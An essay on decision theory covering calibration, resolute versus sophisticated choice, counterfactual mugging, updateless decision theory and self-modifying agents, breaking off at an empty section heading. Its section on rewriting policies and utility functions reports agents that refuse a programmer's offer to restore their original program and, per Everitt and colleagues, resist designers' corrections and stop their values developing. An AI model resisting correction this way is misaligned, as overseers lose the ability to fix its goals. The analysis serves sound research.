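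Calibration is a test of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If it rains on half of the days like tomorrow, Ann's probability is calibrated and Beth's is too low. To apply the test, we have to ask Beth for her probability, because we can't infer it from her sales. This is usually not a problem, since people can usually say how likely they think something is.

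Sleeping Beauty's guesses are harder to score, as Armstrong points out. Suppose the experiment is run 1,000 times, with 500 heads and 500 tails. Beauty wakes 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If she always guesses tails, she's right in half of the runs and on two thirds of her awakenings. The dispute is only about which count matters, which again depends on how she cares about her awakenings. We can't test a prior over whole worlds this way at all, because we have only one history to check it against.

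### When the other branches are real

Price's paper is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Standard quantum theory gives each result a probability, but it's unclear what a probability could be if all the results happen. Hilary Greaves proposed that the probability measures how much a rational agent should care about what happens in the branch where that result occurs. Defenders of this view hope to show that rational agents must weight branches by the standard quantum probabilities. Greaves's "caring measure" is close to Dai's fourth answer.

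Price prefers this to saying that the agent is uncertain which branch it will end up in. He asks us to imagine someone whose decision will affect a group of children, and who then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. The person can reasonably go on caring about all the children, so he doesn't need a probability of being any particular child. If he learns instead that only one of them will survive, and he doesn't know which, he does need probabilities, because only the survivor will benefit. Classical uncertainty is like the case with one survivor, and many worlds is like the case in which every child lives.

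Price then uses the point against Greaves. If all the branches are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole collection of them, and rationality alone doesn't determine what those preferences should be. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will leaves nobody worse off, but many people would think it worse because it's unfair. Someone who cares about fairness between branches could make choices that no weighted sum of the branches' utilities would recommend. Someone else might buy lottery tickets in every branch to ensure that one descendant wins the jackpot.

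Price also offers his own feelings as evidence. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg and that surgeons can replace it by copying his whole body and taking the copy's good leg, which leaves him with two legs and his copy with none. He would be much less happy about this than about running a small risk of losing a leg himself, and it wouldn't comfort him to hear that the copy was in a branch with very low weight. Price allows that such intuitions may be mistaken, but says that somebody has to show that they are.

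This matters for Dai's fourth answer, because that answer also assumes that all possible worlds are real. If they are, the agent that wanted its worst-off self to do as well as possible, whose choices no caring weights could reproduce, has a reasonable preference about how to share things among real people. But if only one world is real, sharing between heads and tails makes no obvious sense. Before the toss, the 50% on heads is ordinary uncertainty about which world you'll get. Price thinks that in this classical case there is nothing at the level of the whole collection of worlds to have preferences about. He considers whether someone might care about the probabilities themselves, but thinks it would count against any view of probability if it made sense of this, since people want good results, not just results that were likely to be good.

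### After the coin has landed

Someone who has seen tails and is willing to pay Omega will also buy a ticket that costs 99 cents and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. By the updateless calculation, the policy of buying after seeing tails gains a cent in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world, where they never see tails. Someone who refuses to pay Omega will buy the ticket too. If we infer beliefs from bets in the usual way, both are certain of tails, so the payer's weight on heads can't be a belief that the coin landed heads.

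The weight on heads doesn't behave like an ordinary value either. If the payer learns that the coin had a nine-in-ten chance of landing tails, the weight on heads falls to one ninth of the weight on tails, and they pay Omega only for a prize above $900. We don't usually care less about people because a coin was unlikely to favour them. The payer is using an old probability to decide how much to care now, and whether we record it as a utility or leave it in the decision rule is a choice about how to describe them. We can't settle that choice by watching what they do in the mugging, just as we can't infer Beth's forecast from her sales.

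The refuser has dropped the heads world and the payer has not, which makes a difference of up to $100 each time Omega asks for the money. It is a further claim that the refuser changed *preferences* by dropping that world. The two cities lend this claim some support, but in Nesov's version of the mugging, Hanson's convention and the ticket both point to a change of belief. Neither explains why the payer, who has the same belief, should still count a world that both of them know never happened.

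## Resolute choice and preferences about what might have been

Long before Nesov described the counterfactual mugging, economists and philosophers were arguing about people whose choices depend on what might have happened but didn't. Their examples involve lotteries, coin flips and someone who makes a plan and later gets a chance to drop it, but no predictor. The argument is about *separability*, the principle that an agent partway through a series of choices and chance events should choose as if what remains were the whole problem. Branches that chance has already ruled out should therefore make no difference.

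### A lottery in two stages

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that still pose a problem for expected utility theory. Somebody draws one of 100 tickets at random, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
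| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. But within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option you take, and the two choices offer the same options on the other eleven tickets. Under the condition called *independence*, tickets that pay the same either way shouldn't affect your ranking, so you should play safe both times or gamble both times. Anyone who maximises the expected utility of money obeys this condition.

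Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) discusses a two-stage version adapted from the economist Mark Machina. You first learn whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, you have nothing to decide. If it isn't, you choose between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. This choice is the same in both lotteries, so an agent who obeys independence (the "separability" of Thoma's title) must choose the same way in both.

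Thoma's example is Frieda, an agent with the usual Allais preferences. Once she reaches the remaining problem, she wants the sure million. In the second lottery, choosing it gives her an 11% chance of $1 million overall, although before the draw she would have picked the 10% chance of $5 million and would even have paid somebody to hold her to that gamble.

If Frieda is *naive*, she plans to gamble and then changes her mind. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees the change and picks the best of the plans she would carry out. If she is *resolute*, she gambles because that was the plan.

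*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) gives an example of how sophistication can leave an agent worse off. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. An agent who judges every bet by its worst possible odds has two options. The safe one pays 1 if the ball drawn is green and 0.5 otherwise. The other pays 1 on green and, if the ball isn't green, lets her bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1.

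Planning to bet on blue is worth two thirds to her beforehand, since 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green whatever the mixture. Planning to bet on amber is worth one third, and the safe option is worth one half. But once she hears that the ball isn't green, blue might have no chance, while amber has at least one in three, so she will bet on amber. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the safe option, whereas a resolute agent sticks to the plan to bet on blue, which is worth two thirds. Siniscalchi adds that a sophisticated agent may turn down free information if doing so also limits her later options, much like the evidential agent who paid for a blindfold.

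Hill (2020) thinks that theorists have misstated dynamic consistency, and that a better statement would remove its conflict with preferences about what might have been. Most theorists accept the conflict and argue about which principle to give up.

### Hammond's defence of separability

The best-known case for keeping separability comes from the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts with rules for how to behave in decision trees, which are diagrams of an agent's possible choices and the chance events between them. He imposes two main conditions on these rules, and explains them less technically in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). The first is that behaviour at a given point must be the same whether we treat that point as part of a larger tree or as the start of a smaller one. Hammond calls this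 consistency, but it is the same condition as separability. The second, which he calls consequentialism, is that behaviour must depend only on which consequences the agent can bring about and with what probabilities, and not on the order of the choices and chance events.

Together these conditions rule out Frieda's preferences. Suppose the rule requires her to take the sure million when the choice between it and the gamble is the whole problem. By consistency, it must require the same after the first stage of either lottery. But each two-stage lottery gives her the same overall chances to choose from as the one-stage version, so by consequentialism she must take the safer option in both of Allais's original choices. If the rule instead requires her to gamble, the same reasoning means she must take the riskier option in both. With a further condition that prevents sudden jumps in behaviour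 as probabilities change, Hammond proves that she must maximise expected utility.

He describes consistency as "almost tautological". An agent at any point in the tree faces only the part that remains, so an earlier recommendation to act differently has no force. He allows an exception for a past resolution that still matters ethically, but he would then count the resolution, and whether the agent honours it, among the consequences.

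Hammond's argument does not apply to the counterfactual mugging, because each end point of his trees has one fixed consequence. In the mugging, the amount at the end of the heads branch depends on what the agent would do on the tails branch, so we can't draw the problem as one of these trees. An updateless agent that wants only money satisfies his conditions in every tree he considers and still pays Omega. Frieda conflicts with separability because of her attitude to risk, while the agent that pays Omega conflicts with it because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

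### The mother and the treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected separability instead, using an example about a mother. She has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

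We can put rough numbers on her preferences by scoring each option as 1 minus the difference between the children's chances of getting the treat. In the right-hand column, we assume that she would have given Benjamin the treat if he had won.

| Option after Abigail wins | Score ignoring the toss | Score counting the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Give Abigail the treat | 1 − (1 − 0) = 0 | 1 − (0.5 − 0.5) = 1 |
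| Toss again | 1 − (0.5 − 0.5) = 1 | 1 − (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 |

A mother who takes the toss into account gives the treat to Abigail. If she ignored it, she would toss again, and she would have the same reason to do so after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

Her present preference therefore depends on an outcome that did not happen. Giving the treat to Abigail is fair because Benjamin would have had it if the coin had landed the other way. If the mother discovered that the coin had Abigail's side on both faces, she would want a new toss, even though her remaining options would be the same. The payer's choice in the mugging also depends on how likely the other result was.

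But caring weights cannot represent the mother's preferences, because they make each branch add its own amount to the total. She prefers "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" to "Abigail either way", so on tails Benjamin must add more than Abigail. She also prefers "Benjamin on heads, Abigail on tails" to "Benjamin either way", so on tails Abigail must add more than Benjamin. No weights can satisfy both requirements, because she values a relation between the branches, as did the agent who wanted its worst-off self to do as well as possible.

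Machina gave a similar account of people like Frieda. For him, a risk that someone has run and survived is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still matters to her choice. Someone who has eaten half a meal doesn't choose the rest as if she were starting dinner. If this is right, Frieda should judge the sure million as part of a lottery in which she had an 89% chance of getting nothing, and take the gamble. She has ranked whole lotteries the same way all along, so her preferences have not changed and she needs no willpower to keep to her plan.

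### McClennen's resolute agent

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The usual objection is a dilemma. Suppose Frieda resolves to gamble, and the draw then lets her take the sure million instead. If she still prefers the million, she acts against her preferences by gambling. If she no longer prefers it, her preferences have changed, and the new ones explain her choice without appeal to her resolve.

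Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, illustrates the first possibility. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking would only make you ill. If you foresee that you won't drink, you can hardly form the intention to. A resolute person can form it and drink, but in the afternoon drinking seems to bring about nothing they want.

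Part of McClennen's answer is to reject separability. Frieda would take the sure million if she faced that choice with no history, but it doesn't follow that she prefers the million when she reaches the choice while carrying out a plan. The objection assumes that her real ranking is the one she would have had without the plan, and separability is the only reason to assume that.

He also argued that a resolute agent does better by its own standards. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a critical chapter on his work, he wanted a plan that the agent could defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Using outside help to stick to a plan uses up resources that you value at both times. If Frieda would otherwise pay $1,000 to bind herself, being resolute leaves her $1,000 richer whichever ticket comes up.

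A critic can reply that once Frieda faces the sure million, she has already saved the $1,000 and would keep it if she dropped the plan. McClennen and Gauthier answer that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns, even when it leads to an act that does not. Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, thinks that a rational planner will generally avoid changes of plan that they would regret at the plan's end.

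These defences don't carry over easily to the mugging. Someone who drinks the toxin in the afternoon is a millionaire because they were the kind of person who would drink it, and Frieda has her $1,000. The person who pays Omega after tails has gained nothing from being a payer, because all the benefit comes on heads. After tails, the plan therefore looks good only to someone who still cares about the heads branch. Nesov's payer also has no earlier plan to honour, only a policy that they *would have* adopted. Someone who thinks it rational to carry out the plans they have made could still see no reason to act on such a policy.

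### Rabinowicz and the adjustment of preferences

Rabinowicz accepts the second half of the dilemma. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), he describes resolute choice as a later adjustment of preferences to the chosen plan. Frieda decides before the draw to gamble, and by the time she faces the sure million, she prefers the gamble. Unlike the creature whose goals change at midnight, she changes because of her plan, and her new preferences agree with it.

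His own proposal, *wise choice*, combines this adjustment with foresight. A sophisticated agent assumes separability when it predicts its later choices. McClennen's resolute agent assumes that a series of choices is no different from a single choice of a whole plan. Rabinowicz rejects both assumptions. He explains in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020) that a wise chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, as a sophisticated one does, but predicts each later choice from its present preferences conditional on being in that situation, with that history. Frieda would ask herself what she prefers on the supposition that she has planned to gamble, has survived an 89% risk of nothing and can now take a sure million. If she prefers the gamble, she can plan on it, but if she prefers the million, she should expect her future self to take it and plan accordingly.

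This allows for people who can adjust to some plans and not to others, which seems realistic. It also means that a person may lack resolve, so it isn't enough to show that a plan is best.

### What each side means by a preference

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a preference is. Hammond begins with behaviour and proves that it reveals an ordering of the options, so a preference is whatever choice reveals. If Frieda takes the gamble, she prefers the gamble. Nobody can act against their preferences in this sense, so the first half of the dilemma does not arise. The second half becomes trivial, because any agent that sticks to its plan counts as preferring to do so.

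Rabinowicz needs preferences to be states that explain choice, because otherwise adjusting them to a plan would be the same thing as carrying out the plan. McClennen's reply also fits this view better than the view that preferences are patterns of behaviour, since he wants the plan to be part of the explanation of why Frieda ranks the options as she does. Machina's mother is an easier case because she can give fairness as her reason for refusing a second toss. We can see that she isn't overriding a preference without deciding between the two views.

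If preferences are whatever choice reveals, the payer in the mugging prefers paying by definition, and calling updateless choice a disguised change of preferences isn't interesting. If preferences are states that explain choice, the claim is substantive, but handing over $100 is only weak evidence for it.

Thoma asks which of an agent's attitudes determine its ends, the things rational choice is supposed to serve. If Frieda's preferences among the prospects still open to her determine her ends, then her ends change when the draw leaves her facing the sure million, and she is right to take it. If her preferences among the lotteries available at the start determine them, they stay the same, and she is right to gamble. Hammond needs both standards, because separability is attractive on the first and keeping to the original plan is attractive on the second. But neither standard gives Frieda a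 reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

Thoma's diagnosis applies well to Christiano's reading of updating. On the standard of open prospects, learning something can change what an agent ought to aim at even if it learns nothing new about what it likes. Frieda keeps her original ranking of the full lotteries, but after the draw that ranking no longer bears on what she should do. Christiano would say she has stopped caring about the other branches, while someone who judges her by her initial ranking would say she has made a mistake.

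Thoma gives the example of someone with a strong desire for certainty, who might choose a prospect that is worse whatever happens simply because they know in advance what they will get. If attitudes to prospects count as ends, nobody could criticise this person for failing to serve their ends, because certainty is one of them. To be able to criticise the choice, we have to say that only attitudes to outcomes count. But then Frieda's attitude to risk is just a way of pursuing money, and Thoma argues that she can keep it and avoid paying to bind herself by sticking to her plan.

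### Describing outcomes more finely

Some defenders of expected utility theory say that the mother never violated it, because our descriptions of the outcomes, "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", left out something that matters to her. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), holds that we should treat two outcomes as different whenever they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On this view, Abigail getting the treat because she won a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her.

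Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 1 to a child getting the treat by winning a fair toss, and 0 to a child getting it any other way, including by winning a toss held after she has set aside the result of an earlier one. Before the toss, tossing is worth 1 and giving the treat without a toss is worth 0. After Abigail wins, giving her the treat is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 0. With these utilities, the mother maximises expected utility and obeys separability. Benjamin's argument fails because a second toss no longer leads to the outcomes that made the first one attractive. The utility of the actual outcome now depends partly on what might have happened.

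The same method also accounts for the payer. An ordinary updating agent will pay if it ranks "lost $100 as someone who keeps to the best policy" above "kept $100 as someone who doesn't". Describing outcomes this way restates the whole-prior function in ordinary words, and it can likewise fit any behaviour.

Hammond accepts this implication. He says that we can expand the domain of consequences until it includes everything ethically relevant, and admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology until we specify one. He would rather people argued about which consequences to include. But if the mother's reasons go into the consequences, his proof becomes harder to use, because it requires a rule for every logically possible tree, with any consequence at any end point. One of those trees has no coin and ends with "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss". It's hard to say what the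 mother should do there, because without a toss nothing could count as reaching that outcome.

Broome's restriction keeps the theory from becoming empty, because not every difference between outcomes makes a preference rational. But it relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, and that was the original dispute. Most people will agree that a fair toss matters, but they are less likely to agree that it matters whether a being you have only just met would have paid you $10,000. Thoma also points out that we can imagine a Frieda who cares only about money and still has the Allais preferences, so adding disappointment or regret to her outcomes would misdescribe her. Rabinowicz likewise concludes that redescribing the problem can reduce wise choice to sophisticated choice, but that this "has its costs and limits".

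### Meacham's initial credences

Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) contains the closest counterpart to the updateless rule in academic philosophy. It responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who described cases in which an agent that cannot bind itself makes a series of sensible choices that ends in disaster. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many slices. Whatever she does with the other slices, taking one more never makes a finite number infinite, so she takes every slice and is expelled.

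Arntzenius and his co-authors thought this did not count against standard decision theory, because Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop. Meacham argued that this defense has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. He considered a rule on which an agent evaluates its options by its initial credences (degrees of belief) instead of its current ones.

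In the mugging, an agent following such a rule compares paying with refusing using the initial probability of one half for heads, and so pays. No one needs to have made a plan, so the rule avoids the difficulty that McClennen's defence has with Nesov's version. The rule also leaves the agent's utilities unchanged. Someone who follows it can be certain that the coin landed tails and want the same things as someone who refuses, differing only in which probabilities they use to choose.

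We can still translate this agent into an updating one with caring weights, by the same algebra as before, so we can't show that Meacham's description is the right one by looking at choices. His description has the advantage of using ingredients the agent already has, but it shares the problem Dai found with priors. If we have no basis for judging which initial credences are reasonable, then an agent that keeps acting on them makes choices that depend on an arbitrary starting point long after the evidence has come in.

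### What people do in the laboratory

To find out which kind of chooser people are, John Hey and Gianna Lotito (2009), in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, observed participants' decisions in a set of decision trees and how much they valued the chance to face each tree. Naive and resolute people value a tree equally at the start, because both expect to carry out the best plan, so only their later decisions distinguish them. Sophisticated people value it less if they foresee that they won't follow through. Hey and Lotito found that most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute participants, and that very few were sophisticated.

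John Hey and Luca Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic Decision Making*, found a different mixture of decision-makers. Their participants divided money between possible outcomes in two stages, separated by a chance event. Most appeared to be resolute, a substantial minority sophisticated and only a few naive.

The gap between the two studies suggests that the shares depend on the task, and perhaps on the model of risk attitudes used to sort people. The sorting works only for people who depart from expected utility. Someone who maximises it would act the same way in these trees under all three ways of choosing, so their choices are no evidence of how they would treat a plan they had come to dislike.

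Neither study could distinguish following a plan from having changed preferences. The experimenters count people as resolute if their later choices fit their initial ranking. That would include someone who carries out a plan they no longer like, someone who has adjusted their preferences to the plan, as Rabinowicz describes, and someone like Machina's mother, whose preferences depended on the earlier risk all along. All three make the same choices and put the same value on the decision tree beforehand.

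Siniscalchi shows how to infer later preferences from earlier choices between decision trees. In his urn problem, the agent would like to commit to betting on blue, but puts no value on being free to choose blue later if amber is also available. If she predicts herself correctly, she must expect to prefer amber later. This inference works for sophisticated agents, who plan around what they will want, but not for resolute agents, who expect to bet on blue whatever they may want at the time.

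Experimenters could ask participants whether they were tempted to drop the plan. The answers would be some evidence of their preferences if a preference is a state that explains choice. But if preferences are whatever choice reveals, a resolute participant who reports being tempted still preferred the plan, because they followed it.

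## Commitment, preference rewriting and bargaining between selves

An agent that updates and refuses to pay Omega today can turn itself into one that pays in future. It can do this in several ways, only some of which replace its utility function.

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny asks why someone who was not born updateless might act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. He wants a non-circular answer, because acting updatelessly usually means doing something that looks bad from one's current perspective. He imagines a person who has no indexical preferences and chooses in an ordinary way, such as by trying to cause good outcomes, and describes four motives that might lead this person to act updatelessly.

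### One general commitment

An agent that expects to meet Omega could sign a contract to pay, but it can't list every problem it may face. So it makes a single general commitment to do, in any later problem, what it would have wanted to commit to if it had known about the problem when it made the commitment. If the agent follows a theory X, people call the successor it builds this way *Son of X*.

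According to X, this is simply a good act. Suppose a causal agent thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting Omega tomorrow. Becoming a payer today is worth 0.001 × 4,950 = $4.95 to it, because its new disposition will cause Omega to predict payment. The agent's utility function stays the same, but it chooses later acts differently, using its beliefs on the day of the commitment as a permanent prior.

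The commitment covers only uncertainty the agent still had when it committed. If it had already seen the coin land tails, it had no reason to include that coin, so the commitment can't help an agent that already faces the mugging when it comes into existence.

Whether an agent commits to paying also depends on the decision theory it starts with. Suppose Omega predicts an agent's behavior on Sunday, the agent commits itself on Monday, and the coin lands tails on Tuesday. If the agent was causal, it reasoned on Monday that it could no longer affect the prediction, so it didn't commit to paying in this case and it keeps its $100. If it was evidential, it could treat its Monday decision as evidence of what Omega had predicted, so its successor pays. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that this problem matters little for humans because nobody has yet predicted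 us accurately enough.

The essay calls the general commitment the "great commitment" and considers it good almost by definition. In its simplest example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret about you unless you pay him $100. The threat costs him a little, and he makes it only if he expects you to pay. Someone who has already committed to refusing almost never receives the threat. On this account, we can still use decision theory to judge which acts are rational, and use a separate theory of commitment to decide when to make our later selves act otherwise.

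The essay's hardest case adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill. A man must take one of two boxes. The right one will cover his living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one contains a visible bomb that will burn him to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected him to choose the glitter. If it had expected him to choose the left box, it would have put nothing in it. Beforehand, the man would have accepted such a tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, so his commitment requires him to take the bomb. He weeps, reaches for the glitter, finds that he can't touch it, and takes the bomb.

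He clearly hasn't stopped wanting to live, which fits the definition of a commitment. But he holds back because he would hate himself for betraying his past self, and he presumably didn't feel this way before he committed. Defenders of resolute choice faced the same difficulty, because a commitment that exists only in someone's mind may work by giving them a new desire.

### Motives that apply at the moment of choice

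Another motive for paying that Stastny describes is intrinsic concern for counterfactual worlds. Someone who already cares about the heads world, and who accepts that their choice is linked to what happens there, has a reason to pay without any earlier step. They might care because the other world really exists, though Stastny admits that one could then dispute the word "counterfactual". This motive works even for someone born into the mugging, provided they find it likely enough that the other branch exists. It helps less when Omega bets on a digit of pi instead of a coin, because Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about a world where the digit is different, since no such world is possible.

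This motive justifies paying only if someone already has the concern. Others could acquire it only by changing what they value, and the advantages of being a payer would give them a reason to do so only before Omega makes its prediction.

The next motive for paying is the suspicion that you are in a simulation. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, so Omega is not strictly honest. Let s be the probability you give to being the simulation, and suppose you care about the real person's money either way. Paying earns that person $10,000 if you are simulated and costs them $100 if you are real, so you should pay if 10,000s > 100(1 − s), that is, if s is above 1/101. If s is one half, the expected value of paying is $4,950, the same as before the toss. Your beliefs about whether you are the simulation fully explain why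 you pay in this case.

Stastny lists several complications. Simulating a very capable agent in full would take a lot of computation, and a rougher simulation might choose differently. Omega could also simulate somebody who reasons as you do but wants different things. If you want paperclips and the simulated agent wants staplers, neither of you gains by paying for the other's sake. Some ways of assigning probabilities to being a given copy, when paired with the wrong decision theory, also lead an agent to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

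The last motive is that every alternative seems worse. A person might reject causal decision theory because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory because it pays in *XOR blackmail*. There, a predictor who knows whether your house has termites writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it doesn't affect whether the house has them. An updateless agent doesn't pay, since a policy of paying would only bring it more letters.

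Stastny doesn't think failing to pay Omega is a strong reason to reject the other theories, because whether it counts as losing depends on one's perspective. He is more persuaded by the objection that updating theories require a probability of finding yourself in your present situation, and he considers assigning one dubious. A commenter replied that nobody can avoid assigning one, because anyone who learns from their own existence needs to know how likely it was in each possible world.

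| Motive | What changes | What stays the same | When the agent then pays Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitment | How it chooses later acts | Its utility function | When the coin was still uncertain on the day of the commitment |
| Concern for counterfactual worlds | Nothing, if it already cares; otherwise its utility function | It goes on updating | On any coin, if it accepts the dependence link |
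| Suspicion of being simulated | Its beliefs about where it is | Its utility function and decision theory | Whenever simulation is likely enough and it cares about the person outside |
| Rejection of the alternatives | Its decision theory | Its utility function | Always in principle, depending on the prior it adopts |

### Rewriting a policy or a utility function

A machine could make these changes by editing its own program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent with this ability would use it. They examined the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals.

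Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts in turns. On each turn it chooses an act, makes an observation, and uses its utility function to give the history so far a score between 0 and 1. It aims to maximize its total score, with each turn counting for less than the one before by a fixed factor. Each act also has an extra part. Under *policy modification*, this part names the policy the agent will follow from the next turn. Under *utility modification*, it names the utility function the agent will have from then on.

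An agent can reach any new pattern of behaviour either by committing to a policy or by rewriting its preferences. Instead of installing a policy directly, it can install a utility function that gives 1 for following that policy and 0 for anything else. The same construction fits a utility function to an agent that always takes the first option it hears. Rewriting the utility function, in turn, affects the world only through the policy the agent then follows.

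What an agent does with these abilities depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can give itself a utility function that scores everything as 1. Suppose the program now averages 0.6 a turn, and each turn counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one, so that a steady score of 1 adds up to 10. If it used the bug, it would stop trying to win, and its play would be worth only 0.1 a turn by its original utility function.

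| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have by then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't realise the change will affect its play, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, any policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. They conclude that Omohundro's argument works only for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves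 and judge those effects by their present goals.

The proof assumes that the agent's observations depend on its acts and not on how it has modified itself. Omega breaks this assumption, since whether the agent gets the $10,000 on heads depends on the program it is running. The guarantee also covers only situations that occur, so a modified agent might act badly in situations it never reaches. Such behavior is harmless in chess, but in the mugging the prize on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

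### Which change a money-maximiser would accept

The theorem therefore doesn't settle what happens in the mugging, but we can work out what a realistic agent would do. Suppose it wants only dollars, normally updates, and can edit itself before Omega studies it. Installing the paying policy is worth $4,950 more than making no edit. Installing a utility function that makes it pay is worth just as much, because its later self will hand over the same $100 in the same circumstances.

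It should therefore make one of the two changes, but if both are exact it has no reason to prefer either. An inexact rewrite of its preferences could do harm. Suppose the agent gave itself a bonus worth $200 for each $100 it handed to Omega. It would pay on tails, for a net gain of $100 by its new values, but it would also spend up to $100 to arrange another request from Omega with no prize attached. By its old values, this would waste up to $200, counting the $100 it then handed over. A realistic agent that foresaw the problem would install the policy or write a more careful utility function.

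Whether rewriting preserves an agent's goals depends on what we mean by preserving them. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected utility according to its *original* function, and both changes are improvements by that measure. But someone told that an agent preserves its goals would probably expect it to still have them afterwards. The rewritten agent values something other than money, so preserving goals in Everitt and colleagues' sense can require replacing them.

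Once the agent has changed, it resists being changed back. Suppose the coin lands tails, and before the agent pays, a programmer offers to restore its original program, which would save it $100. If the agent has the caring weights, it scores paying at 9,900 and being restored at 0, so it declines. If it has the paying policy and judges policies by the prior, it also declines, because Omega can expect an agent that would accept the offer not to pay. We therefore can't tell from an agent's resistance whether it rewrote its goals or only its policy.

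An ordinary updating agent under a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses will pay Omega. But once it has seen tails, it would pay up to $100 to get out of the contract, whereas the other two agents would defend their commitments.

Everitt and colleagues think the main risk with realistic agents is that, if the designers got the original utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose values are supposed to develop as it learns has a motive to change itself so that they stop developing.

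### An earlier self that can choose one's values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was suspicious of a version of updateless choice in which the agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge but looks for the policy that best serves its *present* utility function. He questioned why only the policy should come from the earlier standpoint. He asked how you would know what you care about if you went back so far that you no longer knew who or where you were.

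Ngo first considered letting the earlier self plan for all the utility functions it might later have. That would mean adding up different agents' utilities, and there is no standard way to do that. He then suggested going back to an earlier set of preferences as well, including preferences about how one's values should develop. Such a self might tell you to change your utility function. He admitted this seemed wacky, but doubted it was any weirder than being told to change your policy, since you got your values from some process anyway.

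A case he raised in the discussion shows how closely following a policy can resemble having new goals. You want only paperclips, but in your world lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop-maximiser asks for your resources. Before it knew which world this was, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-maximisers if paperclips turned out to be easy, provided they would do the same for it if lollipops were easy. Suppose either agent's resources can make 100 of the easy product or 1 of the hard one, and the two worlds were equally likely. Then agreeing gains you 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 paperclips on average. Updateless agents hand over their resources, which then go into making lollipops, although the agents still want only paperclips.

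Ngo wouldn't accept every deal of this kind. He thought it would be nuts to give your resources to someone who wants to create pain, just because pain is easier to create than pleasure in this world.

One commenter replied that the updateless rule had always assumed a fixed preference, separate from what the agent knows. On this view, the agent goes back to keep that preference, and a present utility function that differs from it is a mistake. Another suggested that the existing rule would already cover values if the agent treated them as one more thing it observes. Ngo answered that nobody observes their values directly. We need some method to work them out from experience, and he wanted the earlier self to choose it.

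He also suggested that in a mind made of several parts that vote on what to do, committing might mean letting one part keep its vote but stopping it from learning. He compared this to a strong fear of death, and to the way children who have conformity drilled into them go on conforming as adults, when they have more options. People in this position usually feel afraid or ashamed rather than feeling that they are keeping a promise, so from the inside this kind of commitment would be hard to tell from a preference.

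### A contract between selves

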